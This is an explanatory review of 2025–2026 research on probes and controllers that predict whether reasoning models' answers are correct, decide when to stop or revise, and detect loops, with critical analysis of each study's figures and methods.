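Reasoning models often reach an answer, write "Wait" and check it several more times. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to judge whether each intermediate answer is correct. They used five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and the RL-trained QwQ-32B.

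To label the intermediate answers, the researchers split each chain of thought into paragraphs at blank lines and started a new chunk at each paragraph containing a phrase such as "wait", "double-check" or "alternatively". Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then looked for an answer in each chunk and compared it with the known solution. The researchers joined chunks without an answer to the nearest chunk that had one. If a chain for the notebook problem first reaches 31 euros and later 29, the first answer gets the label "wrong" and the second "right".

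The probe reads the last layer's hidden state at the end of each chunk and outputs the probability that the answer is correct. The researchers tried linear probes and small networks with one hidden layer. A linear probe was good enough in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset.

For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe's AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH and 0.67 on a set of logic puzzles. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, it exceeded 0.9 on AIME, but that test had only 104 intermediate answers to 25 problems. With QwQ-32B on GSM8K, the probe accepted 99% of the correct answers but also nearly all the wrong ones.

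An exit rule also needs calibrated scores, meaning that answers with a score of 0.9 are right about 90% of the time. The expected calibration error is calculated by grouping answers by score and averaging the gap between each group's mean score and its share of correct answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues describe this error as below 0.1. Most of their results are, but a few are as high as 0.13 or 0.14.

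Probes for the Llama model transferred well between GSM8K and MATH. On the harder AIME problems, their AUROC fell to 0.69 and 0.76, and their calibration error rose to 0.25 and 0.28. A threshold chosen on easy problems could therefore be badly wrong on hard ones. For QwQ-32B, a probe trained on MATH failed even on GSM8K, with an AUROC of 0.55.

### Choosing the exit threshold

The exit rule accepts the first intermediate answer whose score exceeds a threshold. Suppose the chain for the notebook problem contains these answers, with invented scores:

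| Answer | Tokens written so far | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 150 | 0.30 |
| 29 | 260 | 0.87 |
| 29, after one check | 340 | 0.94 |
| 29, after two checks | 430 | 0.97 |

With a threshold of 0.85, the probe stops the reasoning after 260 tokens, which saves 40% of the full chain. With a threshold of 0.9, it doesn't stop the reasoning until the first check, which saves 21%. With a threshold of 0.25, it would stop the reasoning at 31, a wrong answer that the model was about to correct.

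If the scores are calibrated, an answer with a score of 0.87 has a 13% chance of being wrong. But stopping there costs less than 13% in accuracy, because the model would not have corrected all of those answers. Stopping can also preserve a right answer that the model would later have abandoned. The loss of accuracy is

P(wrong now, right at the end) − P(right now, wrong at the end)

Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested the rule with the Llama model on 500 MATH problems. Without early exit, accuracy was 88.6%. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% of the tokens and left accuracy unchanged. A threshold of 0.85 saved 24% but lowered accuracy to 88.2%, a difference of two problems.

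Using the probe to decide when to stop, with a threshold of 0.8, gave 87.4% accuracy, compared with about 82.5% for always stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers. Both methods used a similar number of tokens.

However, the researchers generated complete chains and then calculated where the rule would have cut them, rather than interrupting a running model. Gemini had already found the intermediate answers, so a live controller would need its own way of finding them. The token savings don't include the computation needed to find them.

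The probe could predict whether an answer was correct before the model wrote it, but less well. A tenth of the way through a chunk, its accuracy was 14 percentage points below the peak of 79%. Even the peak is modest, since about 77% of the answers in this model's training data were correct and a rule that always predicted "correct" might do almost as well. AUROC, on which such a rule would score no better than chance, also rose as the model got closer to the answer.

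### Asking for a revision only when the score is low

Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that their method worked much worse on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model without training in long reasoning. They suggest that this training strengthens the signal of correctness. But Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*, found a strong signal in Llama 3.1 8B with a different kind of detector, LiLaVe, which reached an AUROC of 0.88 on MATH-500. The weaker result may therefore come partly from the probe that Zhang, Chen and colleagues used.

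LiLaVe takes 80 hidden states from each finished answer, one from each of five layers at each of the last 16 tokens. It scores each hidden state with gradient-boosted decision trees, a series of small trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The average of the 80 scores estimates the probability that the answer is correct. The researchers trained a separate detector for most datasets, using 5,000 answers to 1,000 questions.

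On MATH-500, a score based on token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.67, and asking the model to rate its own confidence gave 0.79. Two verifiers with 8 billion parameters, each trained on more than 250,000 examples, reached 0.79 and 0.90. LiLaVe came close to the better verifier with far less training data.

In conditional self-correction, the controller prompts the model to revise its answer only if LiLaVe's score is below a threshold. Piotrowski and colleagues compared this method with always revising and never revising on four sets of mathematics problems.

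| Policy | Answers written per question | Accuracy compared with the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Never revise | 1 | Unchanged |
| Always revise | 2 | 15 to 30 percentage points lower |
| Revise only low-scoring answers | Between 1 and 2 | Clearly higher on two datasets, slightly higher on two |

The large loss from always revising is partly due to the prompt, which states that the model's solution contains mistakes and its answer is incorrect, even when the first answer was right. But Kumar and colleagues found with Gemini 1.5 Flash that a milder prompt can also do harm.

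The reported gains from conditional revision use the best threshold for each dataset. A threshold of zero means never revising, so the best threshold cannot do worse than never revising on the data used to choose it. To measure the real gain, researchers would have to choose the threshold on one set of problems and test it on another. Piotrowski and colleagues note that the best threshold differs between datasets and needs tuning.

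### Sampling more answers only when the score is low

In ordinary majority voting, the model answers a question several times and the most common answer wins. Piotrowski and colleagues made this conditional too. The model first writes one answer, and the controller accepts it if the score is high enough. Otherwise, the model writes n more answers and the controller takes a vote. If a share q of first answers score below the threshold, the average number of answers per question is

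1 + qn

With n = 16 and q = 0.3, for example, this is 5.8 answers instead of 16. On the two datasets with reported results, conditional voting was more accurate than ordinary voting when both used the same small number of answers.

A false alarm does less damage here than in self-correction, because nobody tells the model that its correct answer is wrong and the new attempts don't start from a flawed solution. The main drawback is the extra sampling, although the vote can still replace a correct first answer with a more common wrong one.

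With many samples, choosing the answer that LiLaVe scored highest did worse than ordinary majority voting, possibly because a larger group is more likely to contain a wrong answer with a high score.

LiLaVe scored 1,319 GSM8K answers in about 3.4 seconds on a laptop, while an 8-billion-parameter verifier took nearly 20 minutes on a graphics processor. But the 3.4 seconds do not include saving the hidden states. Counting the time to generate the answers as well, Piotrowski and colleagues estimate that LiLaVe can at most double the overall speed if the verifier it replaces is similar in size to the answering model.

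### Gnosis

Both detectors described so far read only a few positions in the text. *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025) introduced Gnosis, which reads hidden states from the whole prompt and response. It also reads attention maps, which record how strongly each token's computation uses each earlier token.

Gnosis compresses the last layer's hidden states into 192 positions and each attention map into a 256-by-256 grid. Two small networks summarise these inputs, and a third combines the summaries into a probability that the answer is correct. The three networks have about 5 million parameters in total, and the language model's weights stay fixed. Because the compressed inputs are the same size for every answer, the amount of computation the networks need does not grow with the answer's length.

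Ghasemabadi and Niu trained a version of Gnosis for each of five models, using about 14,000 mathematics problems and 40,000 trivia questions. A program labelled the models' answers by comparing them with known solutions. For the largest model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, generating the data and training Gnosis took about 12 hours on two graphics processors and cost about $25.

The table compares Gnosis with Skywork, an 8-billion-parameter reward model (a language model trained to score answers). It lists the AUROC of Gnosis first, then that of Skywork's Qwen3 version.

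| Model that wrote the answers | Competition mathematics | Trivia | Academic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.95 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.84 | 0.80 / 0.76 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 0.96 / 0.89 | 0.89 / 0.73 | 0.82 / 0.73 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.97 / 0.86 | 0.86 / 0.72 | 0.83 / 0.73 |

Gnosis had an advantage on two of these tests because it had trained on the same models' answers to other mathematics and trivia questions, while Skywork is a general judge of answers from any model. Gnosis still led by 0.04 to 0.10 on the academic questions, which were not in its training data.

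Ghasemabadi and Niu also claim that Gnosis consistently beats Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge, but their results include exceptions. On mathematics answers from gpt-oss-20B, Gemini had an AUROC of 0.92 and Gnosis 0.85. Gemini also did better on gpt-oss-20B's academic answers and on the smallest Qwen model's trivia answers.

Reading the whole answer seems to help. With Qwen3 1.7B on mathematics, a probe that read only the final answer token had an AUROC of 0.86, and Gnosis had 0.95. Gnosis still reached 0.92 with either hidden states or attention maps alone, so most of the improvement came from reading more of the text through a larger network rather than from combining the two signals.

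Gnosis judged an answer in about 25 milliseconds at length limits of both 12,000 and 24,000 tokens, while Skywork took 930 and 2,465 milliseconds, respectively. A practical system also has to obtain the attention maps, which fast software often doesn't store in full.

### Early predictions from partial answers

Gnosis was trained only on complete answers, but it also worked on partial ones. On mathematics, its predictions from the first 40% of an answer were as good as those Skywork and the final-token probe made from the whole answer. Ghasemabadi and Niu propose using such predictions to stop a failing chain of reasoning or pass the problem to a stronger model, but they did not test either policy.

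A live controller could not detect when an answer was 40% complete, because the final length is not known in advance. It would have to check at fixed token counts or at the ends of steps, and each check would be another chance for a false alarm.

The evaluation also excludes every response without a valid final answer. For Qwen3 8B on mathematics, 36.4% of responses had no answer and 14.2% had a wrong one, so the test left out about seven in ten failures. Some of the missing answers may come from chains that reached the 12,000-token limit. Stopping early would shorten these chains the most, but we can't infer from the high AUROC whether Gnosis would recognise them.

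### Giving up before the reasoning starts

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Before You Fail*, tried to predict failure before the model wrote anything. They ran four reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on about 120 competition problems and recorded which ones each model solved. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the outcome from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. It was right on 97% to 99% of held-out problems.

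If the classifier predicts failure, the controller writes a short thinking passage for the model, stating that the question is beyond the model's ability and that the model should give only a brief outline. The controller then ends the thinking, and the model writes the outline instead of an answer.

A second detector, the text monitor, tracks confident phrases such as "I think that's it" and uncertain ones such as "I might be wrong" while the model reasons. It doesn't need hidden states. If uncertain phrases dominate for long enough, the controller stops the model and asks for an outline.

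Zhang, Fu and colleagues report that the two methods reduce token use by 62.7% to 93.6%. This range covers only problems that the model got wrong without a detector, and it uses the result of the better method for each model. The table shows the savings with a limit of 4,096 tokens.

| Model | Failed problems, probe | Failed problems, text monitor | All problems, probe | All problems, text monitor |
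|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 17.4% | 62.7% | 5.8% | 20.8% |
| Distilled Qwen3 8B | 69.7% | 37.7% | 16.4% | 8.9% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 86.2% | 80.4% | 42.4% | 39.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.6% | 55.4% | 27.9% | 16.5% |

The probe saves tokens by stopping the model on problems it would have failed anyway. On its failed problems, QwQ-32B normally wrote until it reached the 4,096-token limit, but with the probe it wrote an average of 262 tokens. The problems still count as failures, and the user gets a suggested approach instead of a solution.

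The probe made the models give up on at most 4% of the problems they would have solved, and accuracy fell by 0 to 3.1 percentage points. But the accuracy figures evidently come from longer runs than the token counts do. With the 4,096-token limit, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 4,030 tokens across all problems, so it could not have finished most of the 76.9% it reportedly solved.

The probe flagged 98.9% of gpt-oss-20B's failures, so poor prediction does not explain the small savings with this model. The model sometimes began the outline, then rejected it and started reasoning again. The text monitor's request for an outline worked better with this model. Telling the models in advance that they could give up on hard problems did not change how often they gave up.

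In another test, the researchers trained the probe on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions in many subjects. It flagged at least 90% of the failures on GSM8K and AIME. They do not report how many solvable problems it also flagged, which matters because a probe that flagged every problem would catch all the failures.

The model may also be able to solve a problem that it got wrong once. Zhang, Fu and colleagues generated each solution by always taking the most probable token, so another sampled attempt might have succeeded. A controller that stops the reasoning rules out that attempt, whereas conditional voting would use more computation on the same problem.

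### Why stopping is easier than repairing

Stopping the reasoning correctly requires only a good prediction. Repairing an answer also requires the model to write a better one, which it may be unable to do even when the detector is right.

Suppose that a revision corrects a share a of wrong answers and spoils a share b of right ones. If a share p of the flagged answers are really wrong, revising them raises accuracy only when pa is greater than (1 − p)b, or

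p > b / (a + b)

Before its training with SCoRe, Gemini 1.5 Flash corrected about 10% of its wrong answers on revision and changed 30% of its right ones to wrong ones. If the same rates applied to flagged answers, more than 75% of them would have to be wrong for revision to raise accuracy. Even a perfect detector would have raised accuracy by only 4.6 points, because the model could correct so few of its mistakes. The same detector could have identified all the failed problems, 47.4% of the total, as ones on which to save effort.

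The value of a doesn't matter for stopping, because giving up early saves tokens even on kinds of failure the model can never correct. False alarms still do harm, since each one can stop the model on a problem it would have solved.

However, stopping has less potential to raise accuracy than repairing the reasoning or trying again. Giving up cannot raise accuracy, and early exit can raise it only by keeping right answers that the model would later have changed. Only a repair or a fresh attempt can turn a failure into a success, and a fresh attempt may fail too, as many did in iGSM even with a perfect detector.

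Stopping and repairing also need different information. Zhang, Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may partly detect how difficult a question is. It can still be used to decide when to stop if difficulty predicts failure well. But a repair has to change something specific, and the model could not learn from a low score on the notebook problem that 17 × 6 is 102 and not 108.

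## STARS: inserting ordinary phrases when hidden states jump

STARS is a controller that is meant to redirect a model's reasoning without a trained classifier or fine-tuning. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering*, tested it on three reasoning models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The controller measures how far the hidden state moves from one token to the next. After a sudden jump, it checks whether the model seems to be changing direction or repeating itself, and inserts one of two English phrases.

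### From a jump to a phrase

At each token t, the controller compares the hidden state h_t at one chosen layer with the previous one:

S_t = ‖h_t − h_(t−1)‖ / ‖h_(t−1)‖

The double bars give the length of a vector, so S_t = 1 means that the hidden state moved by as much as its own previous length. A jump counts as a spike if S_t exceeds

τ = median(S) + k · MAD(S)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of values from their median, and a few extreme values hardly affect it. Lee and colleagues computed the median and MAD from a set of calibration problems. They tried several values of k, dropped settings that gave less than one spike per 1,000 tokens, and chose the layer where spikes stood out most. This was layer 13 (τ = 1.509) for the distilled 7-billion-parameter model, layer 27 (τ = 1.730) for the 1.5-billion-parameter one, and layer 2 (τ = 2.245) for Qwen3-4B.

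Most spikes are harmless. The researchers read 151 spikes from chains that had unusually many of them and judged that 110 marked normal steps, such as the start of a calculation. The other 41 came with hesitation or repetition, so a controller that intervened at every spike would have a precision of about 27%.

The controller therefore applies two more tests. It first calculates the cosine between the latest movement, v_t = h_t − h_(t−1), and the previous one. The cosine is 1 if two vectors point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A value below −0.2 counts as a flip. The controller then compares h_t with the hidden states it saved at earlier flips in the same chain. If the cosine with any of them is above 0.9, it diagnoses a loop. Otherwise, it diagnoses a new direction.

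For example, suppose each hidden state had only two numbers and three successive states were (1, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 3). The last movement is (−2, 3), with a length of about 3.6, so S_t is 1.8 and exceeds the 7-billion model's threshold. Its cosine with the previous movement, (1, 0), is −0.55, which is a flip. If an earlier flip had happened at (1, 4), the cosine between (0, 3) and (1, 4) would be 0.97, and the controller would detect a loop.

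When the reasoning takes a new direction, the controller inserts "Wait. I am shifting my reasoning." and a suggestion to check that the direction is valid and grounded in the text. When the reasoning loops, the controller inserts "Wait. This line of thinking is looping. Let's pause and pivot." and a question about whether there is a simpler way to see the problem.

The direction of hidden-state movements is only a loose guide to the reasoning. Two successive movements share the hidden state between them, which the first adds and the second subtracts. This pulls the cosine between the movements below zero, and for unrelated hidden states of equal length it would average −0.5. The measured cosines at spikes are mostly near zero, with 22% below −0.2, but some of those reversals may come from the shared state rather than a change in the reasoning.

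For Qwen3-4B, jumps above the threshold may depend more on the kind of token than on the reasoning. Vectors of equal length can differ by at most twice that length, so S_t can exceed the threshold of 2.245 only when the new hidden state is at least 1.245 times as long as the previous one. These hidden states come from layer 2, where the model has done little processing. Lee and colleagues do not report how many of the 41 troubled spikes pass the flip test, so the precision and recall of the complete detector are unknown.

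### Accuracy and tokens

Two of the six benchmarks test whether a model can handle changes to familiar problems. ConditionedMath has 52 competition problems with an unusual condition, and PuzzleTrivial has 33 well-known logic puzzles altered so that the usual solution fails. One ConditionedMath problem defines aₙ as the smallest positive multiple of 23 that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 7, and asks how often aₙ = aₙ₊₁ for n up to 1,000. The definition does not depend on n, so aₙ is always 92 and the answer is 1,000. The distilled 7-billion-parameter model rejected this reading as too straightforward, tried to find another, and answered 902 after 9,067 tokens. With two inserted phrases, it answered 1,000 after 4,134 tokens.

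The table gives accuracy in percent and average tokens per answer on four of the benchmarks, over five runs.

| Model | ConditionedMath | PuzzleTrivial | AIME25 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 1.5B | 46.5 / 11,371 | 28.5 / 8,882 | 22.7 / 16,192 | 34.7 / 9,842 |
| With STARS | 53.1 / 9,018 | 37.6 / 5,289 | 27.3 / 14,708 | 35.5 / 8,032 |
| Distilled 7B | 48.1 / 9,825 | 40.0 / 9,646 | 39.3 / 14,060 | 47.5 / 7,958 |
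| With STARS | 54.6 / 8,474 | 44.2 / 5,429 | 43.3 / 14,179 | 47.8 / 7,863 |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.5 / 12,630 | 73.3 / 4,372 | 70.7 / 21,064 | 65.6 / 9,080 |
| With STARS | 58.9 / 12,924 | 76.4 / 4,556 | 77.3 / 21,069 | 64.3 / 9,003 |

With STARS, accuracy rose in 16 of the 18 combinations of three models and six benchmarks. The test sets are small, though. The 7-billion-parameter model got six more of 150 attempts right on AIME25 and 17 more of 260 on ConditionedMath. The two distilled models usually wrote less with STARS, while Qwen3-4B's token use changed by less than 6% on every benchmark. Average running time across the models fell from 286 to 251 seconds per problem, which suggests that the monitoring adds little time.

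ConCISE, a rival method that replaces hesitant steps with confident ones and stops early, scored 74.7% on AIME25 with Qwen3-4B, four fewer correct answers than STARS in 150 attempts. Its final chains averaged 7,240 tokens, not counting text it generated and discarded. Lee and colleagues estimate that the discarded text adds about 60%, which still brings the total to little more than half of what STARS wrote.

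The choice of thresholds probably makes STARS look better than it is. The researchers tried nine combinations of the flip and loop thresholds with the 7-billion-parameter model on ConditionedMath and AIME24, which are also test benchmarks, and the combination they adopted had the highest score on both. All nine beat the original model on ConditionedMath, but on AIME24 six of the other eight scored below the original model's 53.3%.

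### Timing and wording

To find out which part of the phrases matters, Lee and colleagues varied the text and kept the detector the same. These are the 7-billion model's results on ConditionedMath:

| Inserted text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 48.1% |
| Only the statement that the reasoning is shifting or looping | 50.4% |
| Only the suggestion of what to do | 51.2% |
| The full phrase meant for the other diagnosis | 53.8% |
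| The full matching phrase | 54.6% |

Swapping the phrases, so that a looping model was told it was shifting and a shifting model that it was looping, led to only two fewer successes in 260 attempts. Choosing the phrase to fit the diagnosis therefore helped very little, and most of the benefit seems to have come from a longer prompt to reconsider. The difference is too small to show that the phrase works best when it matches the model's state, as the researchers conclude.

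Every version inserted its text at steps the detector flagged, and STARS, like NeuReasoner, lacks a control with insertions at random steps, so these results cannot show whether the timing matters. Another test showed that spikes are poor places to stop. When the controller ended the reasoning at spikes where next-token confidence was high, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ConditionedMath fell to 33.1%.

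The published examples suggest that the timing is imprecise. In both successes, each of the four insertions interrupts a formula or a number just after a digit. In one, the controller inserts a loop warning while the model is multiplying 8 by 288, the last calculation it needs before subtracting 2,025. The model recovers and gives the right answer, 279. Hidden states at digits may be similar enough to pass the 0.9 test even when the model isn't looping.

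A fixed hint in the prompt raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on ConditionedMath from 56.5% to 67.7%, compared with 58.9% for STARS. The hint warned of an unusual condition and told the model not to overinterpret it. The same hint did not help the 7-billion-parameter model.

### What "Wait" does without a detector

Both STARS phrases begin with "Wait", the word that Muennighoff and colleagues insert in s1 when the model is about to stop too soon. Their method, budget forcing, can also cap the length of the model's thinking by ending it early. Their 32-billion-parameter model solved 15 of the 30 AIME24 problems without "Wait" and 17 with it. The gains levelled off at six insertions, and frequent insertions could send the model into repetitive loops.

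The choice of word may matter less than inserting one at all. With two insertions, the model solved one more AIME24 problem using "Wait" than using "Hmm" or "Alternatively", and "Wait" tied with "Hmm" on MATH-500 and GPQA. When the controller suppressed the closing marker and inserted nothing, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.2% on MATH-500 and from 57.6% to 55.1% on GPQA.

Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, attributes most of the rise in s1's accuracy curve to the limit on reasoning length. Cutting the reasoning short lowers accuracy, so accuracy rises with length even if "Wait" adds nothing. In s1's published outputs, inserting "Wait" once led to a correct answer on one problem, but with two insertions the model got that problem wrong and solved a different one. The distilled 32-billion-parameter model scored 77.8% on AIME24 with no, one or two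 insertions and kept the same answer at least 97.8% of the time. However, Wu added the word after these models had finished their responses, which may prompt less rethinking than adding it before the thinking ends.

More insertions can also do harm. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, tested three distilled models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In one GSM8K test, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average thinking grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens. They explain this by variance. Suppose a model's answers spread around an average that lies a distance d from the correct answer, with variance σ², and that the reward falls off around the correct answer as a bell curve with variance r². The expected reward is then proportional to

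(r² + σ²)^(−1/2) · exp(−d² / (2(r² + σ²)))

If d is larger than r, the reward is highest at σ² = d² − r². With d = 3 and r = 1, more spread raises the reward until σ² reaches 8, then lowers it. If d is smaller than r, any added spread lowers the reward. On this account, "Wait" scatters a model's answers, which helps if the model is usually wrong and hurts if it is usually right.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers became more varied with each "Wait". That fits the explanation, but real corrections would also increase the variety at first. Ghosal and colleagues recommend using the tokens for several independent attempts and taking a majority vote. Either way, the argument supports using a detector rather than inserting "Wait" routinely, provided that the detector can identify the chains that are going wrong.

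### "Wait" before and after the answer settles

Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, distinguish two roles of the word "wait" when models write it themselves. They cut a chain of thought at many points, ask for an answer at each, and record the probability the model gives to the correct one. In chains that succeed, this probability usually jumps at some point instead of climbing steadily. They place the jump where the average of the next four measurements most exceeds the average of the previous four. A "wait" before the jump, which they call "rethink", tends to revise or extend the reasoning, while one after it, called "recall", mostly rechecks an answer the model has already reached.

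They compared the distilled 32-billion-parameter model, trained on about 800,000 examples, with s1.1, a version of s1 trained on about 1,000. The s1.1 model wrote about 1.5 times as many "waits" before the jump. A "wait" from the distilled model was about four times as likely as one from s1.1 to precede a rise of more than 80 percentage points within 384 tokens. Writing more "waits" per jump leaves a smaller share of them close to it, but this would explain only a factor of about 1.5. Apparently s1.1 had learned to write "wait" more thoroughly than it had learned to correct itself afterwards.

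A controller gains little by inserting "Wait" once the answer has settled, and doing so may unsettle a correct answer. But finding the jump requires knowing the correct answer, so the controller would have to predict the jump, for example from the score of a probe that judges intermediate answers. Hwang and colleagues stress that their analysis is correlational. The distilled model gave "Wait" an average probability of 25.8% at the start of a paragraph in failed chains and 15.4% in successful ones, so a text-based detector could use the word as a warning sign. STARS should be compared with such a detector.

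### Detecting loops from attention

Unlike STARS, RADAR (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, 2026) uses the model's attention weights as its signal rather than its hidden states. It then changes those weights instead of inserting text.

One measure is the division of attention between the prompt and the text generated so far. The other takes each token that occurs in both parts and compares its share of the attention within the prompt, q_P, with its share within the generated text, q_G:

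similarity = 1 − ½ Σ |q_P − q_G|

If three words have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the prompt and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 in the generated text, the similarity is 0.5. A small trained classifier uses the trend of the first measure, a summary of the second and the logarithm of the length to assign the chain to one of four states: direct answering, useful reflection, excessive reflection or persistent looping. If either of the last two has a probability above 0.5, the controller shifts attention towards the pattern of normal chains and keeps doing so until the reasoning ends.

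The classifier chose the right state for an average of 89.8% of chains across five models. However, it may partly recognise the type of prompt rather than the state, because the training examples for each state came from different datasets. With QwQ-32B and Qwen3.6-27B, one kind of attack prompt often failed to cause a loop, but the classifier labelled none of those failed attacks as normal.

Changing the attention lowered the average loop rate from 37.0% to 27.2% and raised accuracy on normal tasks from 67.5% to 71.5%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used prompts designed to cause loops and did not test loops that arise spontaneously. In the one model where they tried it, a simple rule against repeating any three-token sequence eliminated the loops but lowered accuracy on normal tasks by eight points. Activation steering did slightly better than RADAR on both measures in that model.

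RADAR can often act before repetition begins. In successful attacks that used questions with missing information, the combined probability of the two bad states passed 0.5 after about 450 tokens on average, while the repetition began at about 4,450. STARS can diagnose a loop only when it has an earlier flip to compare with. But RADAR, like activation steering, leaves no trace in the text.

### Ordinary phrases and trained tokens

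STARS is much easier to move to another model than a system with trained trigger tokens. It requires choosing a layer and a spike threshold on calibration problems, and its phrases can be rewritten without retraining. The phrase about a new direction also allows for false alarms, since the model can check the direction and find it sound. By contrast, NeuReasoner's training examples always continue with an error.

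The drawback is that the model hasn't been trained to respond to the inserted phrases, so a phrase's effect depends on what the model already associates with it. The difference between s1.1 and the distilled model suggests that this effect varies even among models of the same size built on the same base.

On AIME25 with the distilled 7-billion-parameter model, STARS gained 4.0 points and NeuReasoner 4.5, each over its own baseline. NeuReasoner also halved the number of tokens, mainly because of its detector for easy problems, whereas STARS saved none. Each gain amounts to a handful of extra correct attempts, so the results don't show that fine-tuning a model to respond to a control token improves self-correction more than inserting an ordinary phrase does.

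## What the probes detect: the wrong step or the hard problem

A trigger token is most useful when the controller inserts it close to the mistake. But a detector that predicts wrong answers well may not be able to locate the mistake, since it can reach a high AUROC by detecting which problems are hard. Subhnil and colleagues tested whether probes can find the decisive step on about 36,000 hard mathematics problems, using the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. No single probe did better than a rule based only on the length of the chain.

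### Three kinds of wrong answer

The researchers divided each wrong chain into steps of at least 400 tokens. From the start and from about every second step, they sampled 8 or 16 continuations and recorded the share of correct endings, V. For each step t, they then took the highest share at that step or any later one:

B(t) = max V(u), over all u ≥ t

The chain becomes unrecoverable at the first step where B is 0.1 or less, called the fatal step (abbreviated PIT in the paper). Suppose the shares at steps 0 to 5 are 7/8, 5/8, 0, 3/8, 0 and 0. The share is 0 at step 2 but rises again at step 3, so B stays at 3/8 until step 4, which is the fatal step.

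A failure is a capability gap if B is already 0.1 or less before the model has written anything, and a near miss if B never falls that low. The table shows how common each kind was and how often a probe trained on final answers missed it by giving the finished chain at least a 50% chance of being correct.

| Kind of failure | Share of wrong chains, 4B / 8B | Missed by the probe, 4B / 8B |
|---|---|---|
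| Capability gap | 56% / 53% | 71.7% / 79.7% |
| Fatal step | 39% / 38% | 71.4% / 81.5% |
| Near miss | 5% / 9% | 49.0% / 46.6% |

The high miss rates are partly due to the threshold, because about 80% of all chains were correct and the probe's score rarely fell below 50%. The pattern of which failures it caught is more worrying for a controller, because the probe was most likely to flag near misses, which are rare and might be fixed by a plain retry, and it missed most chains with a fatal step.

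This pattern depends on the probe as well as the hidden states. A second probe, trained on the shares of correct endings, used the same hidden states but ranked fatal-step chains as worse than near misses. The two probes also differed in other design choices, so the labels may not be the only cause of the reversal.

### What the text already reveals

The probe trained on final answers had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier using only eleven text features, such as the number of sentences and how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The probe's lead was therefore about 0.035, and Subhnil and colleagues had decided in advance that a lead of less than 0.05 would not count as evidence that a probe uses information from the hidden states. However, adding the probe's score to the text features raised the classifier's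 AUROC by about 0.04, so the hidden states contributed something.

The researchers also tried to distinguish capability gaps from fatal steps in chains that ended in a wrong answer. They used transcoders, which approximate a model's feed-forward layers with a very large set of features, few of which are active at any token. The table compares a classifier that uses these sparse features with the same classifier using ordinary hidden states, and with the best of twelve baselines that used neither. The baselines drew on the question, its difficulty, the chain's text and length, and token probabilities.

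| Problems included | Sparse features | Hidden states | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, all 1,722 | 0.667 | 0.580 | 0.618 |
| 8B, all 6,372 | 0.721 | 0.646 | 0.666 |
| 4B, 1,294 after removing doubtful labels | 0.643 | 0.581 | 0.578 |
| 8B, 5,078 after removing doubtful labels | 0.700 | 0.638 | 0.617 |

With all the problems included, ordinary hidden states did worse than the best baseline. The sparse features did better, by 0.049 for the smaller model and 0.055 for the larger, so only the larger model met the 0.05 standard. But the sparse features supplied 983,040 numbers per chain, compared with at most 24,576 from the hidden states. The researchers did not test a random expansion of the same size, so the gain may come from the size of the input.

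Some labels were wrong because the grading program rejected correct answers, such as "true" where the key said "yes". A problem that the model solves every time can then look like a capability gap, and a text classifier can pick it out just because it is a yes-or-no question. Removing the doubtful problems widened the sparse features' AUROC lead to 0.065 and 0.083, but only because the baseline's AUROC fell even more than theirs did. Almost two thirds of the removed problems were labelled as capability gaps. The baseline may have fallen because these were grading errors or because they were real capability gaps that were easy to recognise from the question, and the experiment doesn't show which.

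### Finding the fatal step

Fatal steps tend to come late, at a median of 70% of the way through the chain for the smaller model and 75% for the larger. The length rule exploits this by always guessing the same relative position. For a chain of L steps it predicts

t = round(f × (L − 1))

where the researchers fit f on other problems. With f = 0.75 and 21 steps, the guess is step 15. A guess counts as a hit if it is within two steps of the fatal one, which is generous, since five steps contain at least 2,000 tokens.

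The probe used for the smaller model was trained directly on the positions of fatal steps, while the one used for the larger model estimates the share of correct endings at each step.

| Test | Probe's hits | Length rule's hits |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, 2,289 chains | 46.3% | 46.9% |
| 4B, 818 chains with separately sampled labels | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| 8B, hidden states only | 42.9% | 50.3% |
| 8B, with token probabilities added | 40.5% | 50.3% |

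On the 2,289 chains, the probe scored lower than the length rule in all ten training runs. In about a third of the chains, only one of the two was right, so the probe wasn't just copying the rule. Averaging the five probes trained with one setting scored 2.6 points higher than the rule, a small but statistically detectable lead. With the other setting, the lead was too small to distinguish from chance.

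Two flaws in the data could hide a better signal. The software often read hidden states too early, so for about half the chains the reading for the final step came from an earlier step. The labels are also noisy because they are based on a few continuations per step, and Subhnil and colleagues think this noise matters more than the early readings. When they compared two sets of labels for 815 chains with a fatal step, 84 of the chains had a different kind of failure in the other set.

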